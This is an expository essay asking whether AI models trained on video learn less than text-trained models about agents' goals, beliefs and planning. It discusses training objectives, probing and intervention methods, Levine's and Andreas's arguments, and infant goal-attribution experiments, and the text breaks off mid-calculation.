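# Does training on video or on text determine whether AI models learn about goals, other minds and planning?

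## How models learn from text and from video, and how their knowledge is tested

Most large neural networks learn by prediction. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and a video model learns by predicting parts of footage that its trainers have hidden or scrambled. Text and video both contain many examples of people acting for reasons, but they record those reasons very differently, which raises the question of whether a network trained only on video can learn as much about *agents* (people, animals or machines that pursue goals) as one trained on text.

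A three-second clip might show a woman reaching past a red cup on a table and picking up a blue one. A sentence about the same event might read, "She reached past the red cup for her own." The clip records the path of her arm, the shape of her grip and the light on the table, and the sentence leaves out nearly all of that. But the sentence marks her goal with the word "for" and hints at her reason with "her own", and the clip has no labels for either.

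Somebody then swaps the cups, and the woman reaches again. A viewer who thought she wanted the blue cup expects her to reach for it in its new place, while a viewer who only noted where she reached expects her to reach there again. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which infants expected a reach to follow the object. AI models have often predicted a reach to the old location.

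The hypothesis is that a model trained on video learns less than a model trained on text about what agents want, what they believe and how they plan. On a weak reading, existing video models do worse than existing language models on tests about agents. On a strong reading, the modality itself causes the gap, which would remain if both models had equal size, equally suitable training and equally rich material about the same people. The weak reading could easily be true and the strong one false, for instance because people explain motives in writing more often than on video.

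### Training objectives

Language models start from text cut into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, the training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose the text so far is "She reached past the red cup for the", and the next word is "blue". A network that gave "blue" a probability of one half incurs a loss of about 0.7, and a network that gave it one in a hundred incurs 4.6. If an earlier sentence mentioned that she had poured her tea into the blue cup, a network that makes use of the fact gets the lower loss. The formula has no term for desires or beliefs. They matter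 to training only where they help to predict words, and the same is true of the video objectives, with image content in place of words.

*Pixel prediction* is the most direct way to carry the idea over to video. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, cut each clip into small cubes, 16 pixels square and two frames deep, and hid 90 to 95% of them. An encoder processes the few visible cubes, a decoder fills in the rest, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the true and the reconstructed pixels:

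$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - \hat v_i)^2,$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the true values of the hidden pixels and $\hat v_i$ is the network's reconstruction of $v_i$. The choice of what to hide turned out to matter a good deal. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network can fill a gap by copying from the frame before. Tong and colleagues therefore hid the same positions in every frame, which removes the copy wherever little moves. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of 174 kinds of motion, this gave 69.6% accuracy after further training on the task, against 61.5% when they hid whole frames. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) keeps the loss and scales up the model.

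Most video generators use a different form of pixel prediction, *diffusion*, in which the network learns to remove noise. *Wan* (2025) describes an openly released generator that works this way. An autoencoder first compresses the clip by a factor of four in time and eight in each spatial direction. Training then blends the compressed clip $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$ to get $x_t = t x_1 + (1-t)x_0$, and the network learns to estimate the direction from noise to clip, $x_1 - x_0$. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise and follows the network's estimates in small steps, typically around 50. Engineers call the compressed clip a "latent", which can cause confusion with the next method, but diffusion still counts as predicting image content because the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent back into pictures.

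Pixel losses have an obvious drawback for anyone interested in the woman and the cups. The grain of the table covers more of the frame than her hand does, and an error in the grain costs as much per pixel as an error about which cup she picks up. *Latent prediction* tries to get round this by letting the model predict its own abstract description of the missing content. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, introduced the best-known family of such models, V-JEPA (for video joint-embedding predictive architecture). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write its loss as

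$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y} \; \big\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \big\|_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the clip with patches removed, and the encoder $E_\theta$ turns the rest into a list of vectors. The predictor $P_\phi$ takes those vectors, along with learned markers $\Delta_y$ that show which positions are missing, and predicts the vectors for those positions. A second copy of the encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, processes the video $y$ and supplies the correct vectors. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct vectors, over the missing patches only.

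The remaining symbols prevent the encoder from outputting the same vector for every clip, which would make prediction perfect but teach the model nothing. This could happen if training freely adjusted both the prediction and its target. The "stop-gradient" $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks training from adjusting the target side directly. Instead, the target's weights $\bar\theta$ follow the encoder's weights $\theta$ as a moving average, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Bardes and colleagues argue that an ideal predictor outputs the median of the target given what the encoder passes on. The remaining error is then the target's spread around that median, which the encoder can reduce only by passing on more information about the video. They hypothesize that the slow average keeps the predictor close enough to ideal for this argument to hold.

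When a model predicts a learned representation of video instead of its pixels, the target can omit details that nobody could predict. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. The benefit depends on the test. Bardes and colleagues compared two models that were otherwise matched. On Kinetics-400, where the objects in view often reveal the activity, latent prediction scored 73.7% and pixel prediction 68.6%. On Something-Something V2, where the answer depends on motion, latent prediction scored 66.2% and pixel prediction 66.0%.

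The more recent *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) drops the predictor, the second encoder and the stop-gradient. Its single encoder learns to give cropped views of a clip nearly the same description as the whole clip, and a statistical penalty on how the descriptions are spread prevents it from giving every clip the same description. Trained on the same data, it matched or surpassed V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less training computation.

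### Pure and mixed video models

A fair test of the hypothesis needs a model that has learned from video and not from language. Few of the famous video systems qualify. Wan's network receives a text description of each clip as a further input during training, so the full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u(x_t, c_{\mathrm{txt}}, t; \theta) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2,$$

with $u$ the network's estimate and $c_{\mathrm{txt}}$ the encoded text. Language gets in by several doors here. The encoder that produces $c_{\mathrm{txt}}$ is itself a language model, already trained on text. The captions come from a captioning model that Wan's developers built around another language model, Qwen, because the text that accompanied images and videos on the web was often too thin. If a caption reads "a woman reaches for her cup", somebody or something has already named the goal, and a generated video of a purposeful reach can't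 be credited to footage alone.

Commercial generators follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes captions written at several levels of detail with the help of multiple Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a 2026 system that creates and edits video, lists audio, video, images and text as training data.

Video-language models also combine text and video, but they start from a language model and add a visual encoder. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are trained to predict text, not video. Often the encoder has learned from text too. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares SigLIP, an encoder whose representations are aligned with text, with V-JEPA as the visual part of such a system. A simple classifier could tell whether a clip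 ran forwards or backwards with 80.8% accuracy from V-JEPA's output and 65.3% from SigLIP's. A video-language model may therefore fail a test about actions because its encoder lost information about motion before the language model received it.

Video encoders such as VideoMAE and V-JEPA come closest to learning from video alone. Bardes and colleagues trained V-JEPA without text, labels or a pretrained image encoder. But people still chose the footage. V-JEPA 2's training set of over a million hours includes many tutorial videos, as well as Kinetics, a dataset of clips collected to illustrate named human actions. Assran and colleagues also filtered their YouTube footage by retrieving scenes that resemble action-recognition datasets. As a result, most clips show somebody doing something that has a name, although the encoder never receives the names.

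### Attributing goals, having goals and planning

"Learning about agents" covers several abilities that a system can have separately. *Goal attribution* is explaining or predicting an agent's behaviour by what it is trying to reach, as when a viewer expects the woman to follow the blue cup. *Theory of mind* is the broader ability to infer others' beliefs, desires and intentions and to predict behaviour from them. Beliefs matter because they can be wrong. In what psychologists call a *false-belief task*, each cup might be in its own closed cupboard, with the blue one on the left. The woman leaves the room, someone swaps the cups, and she comes back for the blue one. She will open the left cupboard. To predict this, a model must track her outdated belief as well as her goal, because the cup's true position would lead it to the wrong cupboard.

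Having a goal, by contrast, involves two things according to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). The goal controls behaviour in a rational way, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge about the world. *Planning* is choosing present actions by evaluating where possible sequences of actions lead.

A network can represent other people's goals without having any of its own. For example, Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, trained a system on video of unintentional actions. It learned to predict what the person on screen had been trying to do, though it pursues no goals itself.

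The reverse case is an agent that acts on a goal without modelling other minds or looking ahead, simply by picking the available action that scores best. *EVOKE* (2026) tests whether a system's choices follow a goal at all. It pairs two goals in the same situation, with the same history and available actions but a different right action for each goal. A system that acts out of habit gives the same answer both times. The starting agent got both answers right in only 19.5% of 812 such pairs, and more than half of its errors were choices that would have served the other goal. Training on examples with altered goals more than doubled the score.

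Route-finding software plans, but it has no goal of its own and does not represent what the driver believes. The driver supplies the destination, and the program compares sequences of roads. Robot control with V-JEPA 2 is similar in that an operator supplies a picture of the desired outcome. A robot arm's ability to plan its way to a cup is not evidence that the underlying model could attribute a goal to the woman.

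### Four kinds of test

Psychologists developed *violation of expectation* to test infants, who can't answer questions. The infant watches two scenes that differ only in that one breaks a rule, and researchers treat longer looking as surprise. Garrido and colleagues applied the same method to V-JEPA, mainly with physical events such as objects that vanish. The model receives the first frames of a video and predicts the representation of the following ones. The distance between the prediction and the outcome is the measure of "surprise". The test needs no labels, words or extra training. With the cups, one would show several reaches to the blue cup, swap the two cups, and compare the error for a reach along a new path to the blue cup with the error for a reach along the old path to the red one.

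However, prediction error goes up for many reasons. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling, so stopping was physically possible over the platform and impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. Its error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the motion was possible. A test with only the gap would have made the model appear to understand that objects need support.

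Where the error arises also matters. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error over a whole clip with the error at the place and time of the violation. For an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA model trained on video from children's head-mounted cameras, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. Agreement rose to about 89% by the end of training, but the disagreement shows that a whole-clip score can be correct even when the error didn't come from the violation. Some experiments include a control. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, compares the response to an object that jumps to a new position with the response to an object that only changes colour. A test about goals needs a similar control that balances the novelty of the movement against the novelty of the goal.

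A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe can use activations from early in the clip to predict which cup the woman is about to take, those activations contain information about her choice. Probes can detect information that surprise scores miss. Hristov and colleagues used a probe on V-JEPA 2's activations to classify events as possible or impossible with about 58% accuracy, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The same probe on VideoMAE V2 performed at chance.

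A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. The probe learns from labels that people supply, and it may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the probe causality problem, and adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give the clearest demonstration that the information a probe can read from a model may differ from the information the model uses. They tested a vision model that counts objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contain objects, but replacing those activations with activations from an image with a different total didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count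 poorly, but the replacement changed the answer. So a probe can find a goal that plays no part in the model's predictions, or miss one that does.

*Question answering* is the natural test for language models. In the usual false-belief story, a character puts an object in one place and someone moves it while the character is away. The model has to answer where the character will look. The answer is easy to score but hard to interpret, because a model may get it right through familiarity with the story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Ullman in 2023 altered a related story, in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", by making the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, often failed to account for the change. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same problem of interpretation applies when newer models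 are tested this way.

It may also come from a skill that has little to do with minds. A photograph of the cupboard taken before the swap is out of date in the same way as the woman's belief, so a system that can handle one might handle the other by the same means. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) states a finding of this kind in its title.

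Video and text models are also hard to compare by asking questions, because a pure video encoder cannot process language. Assran and colleagues could question V-JEPA 2 only after joining it to a language model, so a correct answer about motives could have come from either part. Input can differ between systems too. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a set of questions about social scenes, some models received video with sound and others received 32 silent frames. Garrido and colleagues had to test their models in different ways, measuring V-JEPA's prediction error but asking video-language models in words which of two clips was impossible.

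*Interventions* change a model's activations and record the effect on its output, as Huang and Chang did with the object patches. *Does Physics Live in the Activations* (2026) applies this method to three video generators, including Wan. The experimenters took random starting points from which a generated ball rolled left, and pushed the activations along the direction that a probe associated with rolling right. The ball changed course in all three generators, which shows that the information the probe read does affect the video. Asking for the change in the text prompt was much less effective, succeeding on 30% of starting points for Wan and under 5% for the other two.

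Video encoders are harder to test this way because they don't produce images or take actions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) changed the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2 and checked the result with a separate probe. The average difference between that probe's reading and the intended direction fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. This shows that the change can be detected by a probe that wasn't used to make it, but not that the model's later computations depend on it.

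Not every feature that helps a probe affects the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing an equal number used only by the probe. Even when changing activations changes the output, that doesn't show what those activations represent. Huang and Chang's middle-layer patches changed the model's count, although the patched activations did not contain an accurate count.

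Planning requires the strongest evidence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model writing a story carries information about a later event only because that information also helps with the current prediction. Following Hanna and Ameisen, the paper treats it as stronger evidence if an intervention changes both the later event and the steps that prepare for it. If a model plans the woman's reach when generating it, changing the encoded target from the blue cup to the red one should change both where her hand ends up and how her arm starts to move.

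## The argument that video teaches less about agents than text

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, published the essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* on 8 June 2025. It weighs two explanations for why language models had succeeded where video models had failed.

One explanation is that language models' training method resembles the way the human mind learns. The method is simple and produces abilities like a person's, which counts in favour of this explanation. The other is that language models skipped the learning that people do, and copied some of the results of human thinking from what people write without the process behind them. Levine calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

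The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who sit in a cave and know the world only from shadows on the wall. For a language model, the shadows are texts produced by human minds. (Another essay, *The Cave Allegory Revisited*, puts GPT in a deeper cave, where it can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talk.) A video model has no such access to people's thoughts. It has to find its own way to describe what a camera recorded, and Levine thinks this explains why video prediction has so far achieved less.

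In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gave the example of a camera pointed outside the building at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could improve its predictions by learning how people behave in crowds or by learning about the ice particles in the clouds, and there is so much to learn about either that it might never get to the other. In text, writers have already cut the scene down to the parts that people care about.

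Levine was explaining a difference in general ability, which doesn't by itself show that text teaches more about agents than video does. A network could copy long division from a million worked examples without representing any of the people who did the sums. The argument about agents also needs an older claim, that predicting a text involves working out something about its writer.

### Language models as models of writers

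In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claimed that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it. Andreas also claimed that these representations shape the words the model predicts, as a writer's state of mind shapes what they write.

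The reasoning starts from how text comes about. A person with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$:

$$(B,D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

The training data contain only the utterances. But one person usually writes the whole of a document, so its beginning carries information about its end. The ideal prediction of the next word averages over possible writers, weighting each by how well they fit the text so far:

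$$p(w_{\text{next}} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a p(w_{\text{next}} \mid a, \text{text})\, p(a \mid \text{text}),$$

where $a$ stands for a writer's state of mind. Somebody who has started to list the evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a model that picks up on this will predict the rest of the list better.

Andreas tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and then had it write its own. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% could only have come from an author who believed everything. A network that ignored authorship would have mixed the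 two sets in almost every article. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, and when Andreas set the starting activations to their average for A articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

Andreas also collects cases from real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing the neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

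Representing a reviewer's attitude to a pair of trousers is much less than representing a mind, and Andreas grants that these experiments show only "narrow slices useful for specific tasks". Still, the networks in the encyclopedia and review experiments were tiny by present standards and had no information about authors except the text. They learned something about the authors anyway, which suggests that training on text pushes networks fairly strongly to do so.

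### The argument and its objections

Levine's and Andreas's ideas together give an argument about agents that neither of them puts in this form:

1. Text often names mental states, such as what people want, believe and intend.
2. A model that predicts text does better if it models the writer.
3. A model can predict most of a video well without inferring anybody's intentions.
4. So training on video puts less pressure on a model to learn about agents than training on text does.

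Text names mental states, and in a way video does too, because people make videos. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups pictures and video with writing and print, as technologies that give people access to information others have created. Someone chose to film the woman and her cup instead of the wall behind her. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) treat this selection as a nuisance. Hours of footage of flowing water would be useful for training a model of fluids, but the web has little of it because hardly anyone would watch it.

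Selection puts purposeful actions in the frame, but it doesn't state their purpose. Titles, subtitles and speech often do, but they are language, so a model that learns from them is no longer learning from video alone. The objection does show that the difference between video and text is one of degree. A viewer can learn more about motives from an edited film, which may show a character's face and then what the character is looking at, than from security camera footage.

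**Predicting text may reward an AI model for representing the writer's mind, or only for remembering phrases.** In many stories, an object is moved while a character is out of the room, and the character still "thinks" it is where it was before. A model could learn that pattern of words without representing a belief. Millière (2026) surveys the wider dispute between people who credit language models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching. According to The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, supporters of the first view cite benchmark scores and the tendency of large models to converge on similar internal representations. Neither kind of evidence would rule out clever use of word patterns.

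Interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues, whose work Andreas describes, edited a language model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory protocol so that it represented the beaker as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour that beaker out. The edit would not have had this effect if the model were only repeating a memorised phrase. But the edit changed a fact about a beaker, and Andreas counts it as a belief only because the protocol describes what one person observes and does. Showing that the model distinguishes beliefs from facts would require editing a belief that conflicts with the facts of the story.

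Not all video can be predicted without considering people's intentions. While a woman's hand rests on the table, a viewer can't tell from the physics of the scene which cup she will take, but can tell from having just seen her pour tea into the blue one. Intentions matter more in longer footage, such as ten minutes of cooking, which nobody could predict by extrapolating the movement of a spoon.

Most training clips are short, though, and a person's choice is still open for only part of each one. Once someone starts reaching for a cup, the path of her arm shows what she has chosen. Some training methods don't even require the model to predict what comes next. VideoMAE hides the same positions in every frame, so the few visible patches include some from the end of the clip, when her hand may already be on the cup. The network fills in a movement whose outcome it has partly seen, which is much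 easier than anticipating a choice.

**Less pressure means less learning.** Step 4 shows only that video puts less pressure on a model to learn about agents, while the hypothesis also requires that the model learn less as a result. How much the weaker pressure matters depends on how weak it is. Weak pressure can be enough for a suitable learner, and infants learn a good deal about agents before they can speak. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that visual representations trained without language now match those trained with it. This rules out the simple argument that video models lag because vision needs words. But the result concerns vision in general, and a representation can be excellent for recognising cups and still contain no information about who wants one.

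### One bit in a clip and in a sentence

With base-two logarithms, a language model's loss is measured in *bits*. If the red and blue cups are equally likely beforehand, a model with no information about which one the woman wants gives the true outcome a probability of one half, so its loss is $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ bit. A model with that information gives the true outcome a probability of one, so its loss is zero. Information about her goal therefore reduces the loss by one bit, both in predicting the clip and in predicting the sentence about it.

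The rest of the clip is different. The figures for the total in the table below are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

| What the model predicts | Total information (invented) | Saved by knowing the goal | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip as pixels | 1,000,000 bits | 1 bit | 0.0001% |
| The clip as an abstract description | 200 bits | 1 bit | 0.5% |
| The sentence | 20 bits | 1 bit | 5% |

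The million bits describe details such as the grain of the table, the flicker of the light and the noise of the camera sensor. A network has limited weights and training, so these details compete with the goal for both. If the same portion of a network could learn either how lamplight falls on wood, saving 500 bits per clip, or what people tend to reach for, saving one, training would favour the lamplight. In the sentence, the goal might compete with a rule of grammar that saves two bits, so the network learns the goal much sooner.

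The clip may still contain the information, and a video model may still be able to learn it. The saving is one bit in every row, so a million such clips offer a million bits, and a network that has already learned the easier regularities can only improve by learning the harder ones. With unlimited capacity and data, the saving's share of the total would make no difference. If the argument is right, video models will learn about goals later than text models and need more data and capacity to do so, but a large enough video model might still catch up.

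The losses used to train actual video models complicate this calculation. VideoMAE minimises squared error and doesn't assign probabilities to whole clips. If such a network can't predict which way the arm will go, it minimises its expected error by predicting the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint arm in each place. It is then penalised for every pixel of both arms. That penalty grows with the size of the arm and could amount to far more than one bit. But small objects often carry less weight in the loss than the background does, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why objects randomly appear and vanish in generated videos.

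In the invented example, latent prediction changes the total enough to raise the goal's share 5,000-fold, to within a factor of ten of its share in the sentence.

That assumes the abstract description keeps the bit about the goal, which the method does not guarantee. In a set of slides, Yann LeCun (2025), the computer scientist who proposed the JEPA approach, notes that the representation leaves out "irrelevant and unpredictable information". For a network that has learned nothing about people, the choice between two cups is as unpredictable as the grain of the table. The abstract description might drop both, and then the share would fall to zero and training would never push the model to learn about the choice. Latent prediction can also fail because the model learns easy shortcuts. *InternVideo-Next* (Wang, 2026) uses two training stages, and the second predicts fixed targets produced by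 the first, partly to reduce that risk.

### The case for video

Levine argues that language models work so well because text preserves human thinking. LeCun agrees with much of this description but sees it as a reason to look beyond text. In *The Annotated JEPA*, Litman (2026) summarises LeCun's view that language is already a highly compressed record of knowledge, so predicting the next token means modelling how people communicate, not physical reality. Predicting what happens in a scene, by contrast, requires understanding how objects persist, move and hide one another.

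LeCun (2022) proposed an alternative in a position paper on autonomous machines. A machine would first learn a world model by watching, without labels, and then use the model to predict, reason and plan at several levels of detail. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, July 2026) reported that LeCun had left Meta to build such models at a startup, AMI, because he was convinced that language models are a dead end. His support for learning by watching does not extend to pixel prediction, which the title of a talk he gave in September dismisses as a false problem, as reported in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026).

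The programme has begun to produce results. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a latent world model for robot control that raised success rates over earlier JEPA planners from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. These gains are in predicting the effects of a robot's own actions. LeCun could be entirely right about the physical world even if models learn little from video about what other people want.

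Yang and colleagues claim more broadly that video generation will be to the physical world what language modelling is to the digital one. They give the example of tying a knot, which is hard to teach using only words. Video records the shapes and positions of objects, how they collide and slide, and the exact movements people use to do a task, and text leaves out most of this. Video can also serve as a common format for action. Robots differ in their joints and controls, but a model can generate a video of any of them completing a task, and a second program can translate the frames into commands for that robot.

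In their Minecraft experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one network on alternating game views and player actions. Given a sequence ending in an action, the network served as a world model by predicting the next view. It also predicted the player's next action from a sequence ending in a view, such as using a pickaxe to break a stone block. This is a simple form of learning about an agent by watching it, but it depended on recordings of the players' actions, which most video lacks. A far larger collection, with over 300,000 hours of Minecraft play, has transcripts of speech but no record of the players' actions.

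Yang and colleagues also mention that a model that learns behaviour and physics together may not distinguish changes that somebody caused from changes that would have happened anyway. In some generated videos, for example, a cup jumps into a robot's hand. A model that treats this as a normal way for cups to move has not distinguished the robot as the agent and the cup as the object, so it has no agent to attribute a goal to.

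Robot builders have since taken up the idea. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes robot models that start from a pretrained video model. These are appealing because a video model already predicts how scenes change, while robots built on vision-language models still have to learn from scarce robot data how words and pixels translate into movement. But these video models also take instructions in language, so their success doesn't show what video alone can teach.

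Levine's own remedy for the weakness of video is to give the model a purpose, as a robot has, so that it can learn what to look at. In the interview with Patel, Levine compared two people who spend a year watching sport. One learns only afterwards that they will have to play tennis, while the other knows from the start and studies accordingly. In the example of the cups, a robot that has to hand the woman the right one needs only a single bit in the million. If Levine is right, video models could get from a task much of what language models get from text. That would make it harder to defend the strong reading of the hypothesis, on which the modality itself causes the gap.

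### Predictions for goals, beliefs and planning

If the argument is right, video models should do well on tests about objects and motion and worse on tests about why agents move as they do. A low score on a test about agents would be weak evidence by itself, because a poor model does badly on everything. The gap between the two kinds of test should narrow as models grow, and narrow faster if the training footage is long enough for intentions to matter.

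Success by a video-language model would be weak evidence that video teaches models about agents. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) gave such models blank videos and asked about the procedure shown. The right response was to abstain, but most of the models described the usual procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 9.3% of the time with ten seconds of blank video and 1.0% of the time with 45 seconds. Models that do this can probably also attribute motives to people without seeing them act.

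On *goals*, the hypothesis predicts that an encoder trained on video without any text will expect a movement to be repeated, even when the objects have changed places. In the test with the swapped cups, its prediction error should be lower for the old path than for the new one. The opposite result from such an encoder would count against the hypothesis if the test ruled out simpler explanations, such as a bias toward whichever object had been touched before.

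The prediction is strongest for *beliefs*, because only mistaken beliefs visibly change what people do, and these are rare in video. If one clip in a thousand shows somebody acting on a mistake (another invented figure), understanding false beliefs reduces prediction loss by an average of a thousandth of a bit per clip. Novels are full of people who are wrong about things, and the narrator usually explains how. If a video-only model expected the woman to open the wrong cupboard, but not when she had watched the swap, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If language models failed on altered versions of the familiar stories, that would also weaken it, because the supposed advantage of text would then be an advantage in remembering stories.

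The argument is least certain about planning, because much of planning has nothing to do with other minds. Moving an arm around the red cup requires knowledge of space and motion, which video shows in abundance. Andreas doubted that language models could plan well, since a network with a fixed number of layers cannot in general carry out a search that branches without limit. One remedy under discussion was to let the model write down its intermediate steps, which current models do at great length. In *ViDecide* (2026), which compares a video generator with language models on puzzles, the language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote a median of 11,200 tokens before giving its moves.

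The video generator in that comparison solved 66% to 90% of the puzzles, depending on the game. A single wrong frame counted as failure, so it had to draw every intermediate state correctly. This shows that video models can produce multi-step solutions, but it is harder to say whether they learned to do so from video. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), which reports similar abilities, calls the training data of current video models "contaminated with language".

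The hypothesis predicts that text-trained models will have their clearest lead in planning that involves other people. Suppose a colleague is standing in front of the cupboard, and the woman can wait, ask or reach around. The best choice depends on what the colleague is about to do and how they would react to being interrupted. Text-trained models should have little or no lead on getting past the red cup. If a video-only model of similar size matched a text-trained model on both problems, the argument from weaker pressure would have failed where its predicted effect should be easiest to see.

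## What infants understand about agents before they speak

Infants start learning about other people months before they can follow a sentence. A three-month-old's expectations about a reaching hand can't have come from a description of what people want, so studying infants is a way to test whether an understanding of agents can arise without language.

The best-known account of what infants expect is *core knowledge*, a hypothesis associated with the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (Liu, Lydic and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the claim that infants have an early set of concepts, with distinct systems for physics, psychology, number and space. The physical system includes the expectation that objects are solid and don't suddenly appear or vanish, and the psychological system includes the expectation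 that agents have goals and pursue them consistently and efficiently. Consistency and efficiency are separate claims, each tested in its own classic experiment.

### Consistent and efficient action

The swapped cups in the example of the woman at the table come from an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) describes the design. An actor repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the infants have lost interest, the toys change places, and the actor reaches either for the bear in its new place or for the ball in the bear's old place. Infants of six and nine months looked longer at the reach for the ball. That reach followed the familiar path, so infants who had learned only the movement should have found it less interesting than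 the other. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object the size of an arm touched the toy, which suggests that they treated a person's reach differently from other motion.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used simple animated shapes to test whether infants expect agents to move efficiently. One shape repeatedly took a curved path past a barrier to reach another. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the shape either followed the same curved path or went straight. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the curved path, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight one. Liu and Spelke (2017) reported the same expectation of efficiency in six-month-olds.

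In both experiments, the familiar movement surprises infants more than the new one. A system that had only learned to expect familiar movements would fail both.

### Inverse planning

Many psychologists explain such results by *inverse planning*, which means inferring an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its observed actions sensible. The observer uses a forward model, which predicts people's actions from their goals and assumes that they usually get what they want with as little effort as possible. The observer then applies Bayes's rule to this model to infer goals from actions.

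Suppose the red cup stands in front of a cereal box and the blue cup stands behind it. The woman can start her reach by lifting her hand or by keeping it level. If she lifts it, either cup costs her 4 units of effort in total. If she keeps it level, the red cup costs 2 and the blue cup costs 6, because her hand has to go all the way round the box. (The numbers are invented.) Models of this kind usually assume that the probability of an action $a$, given a goal $g$, falls off exponentially with its cost $C$:

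$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C(a',g)}},$$

where the sum runs over the actions open to her and $\beta$ sets how strictly she avoids effort. With $\beta = 1$,

$$P(\text{lift} \mid \text{blue}) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(\text{lift} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.12.$$

Her hand goes up. An observer who thought the two cups equally likely beforehand now has

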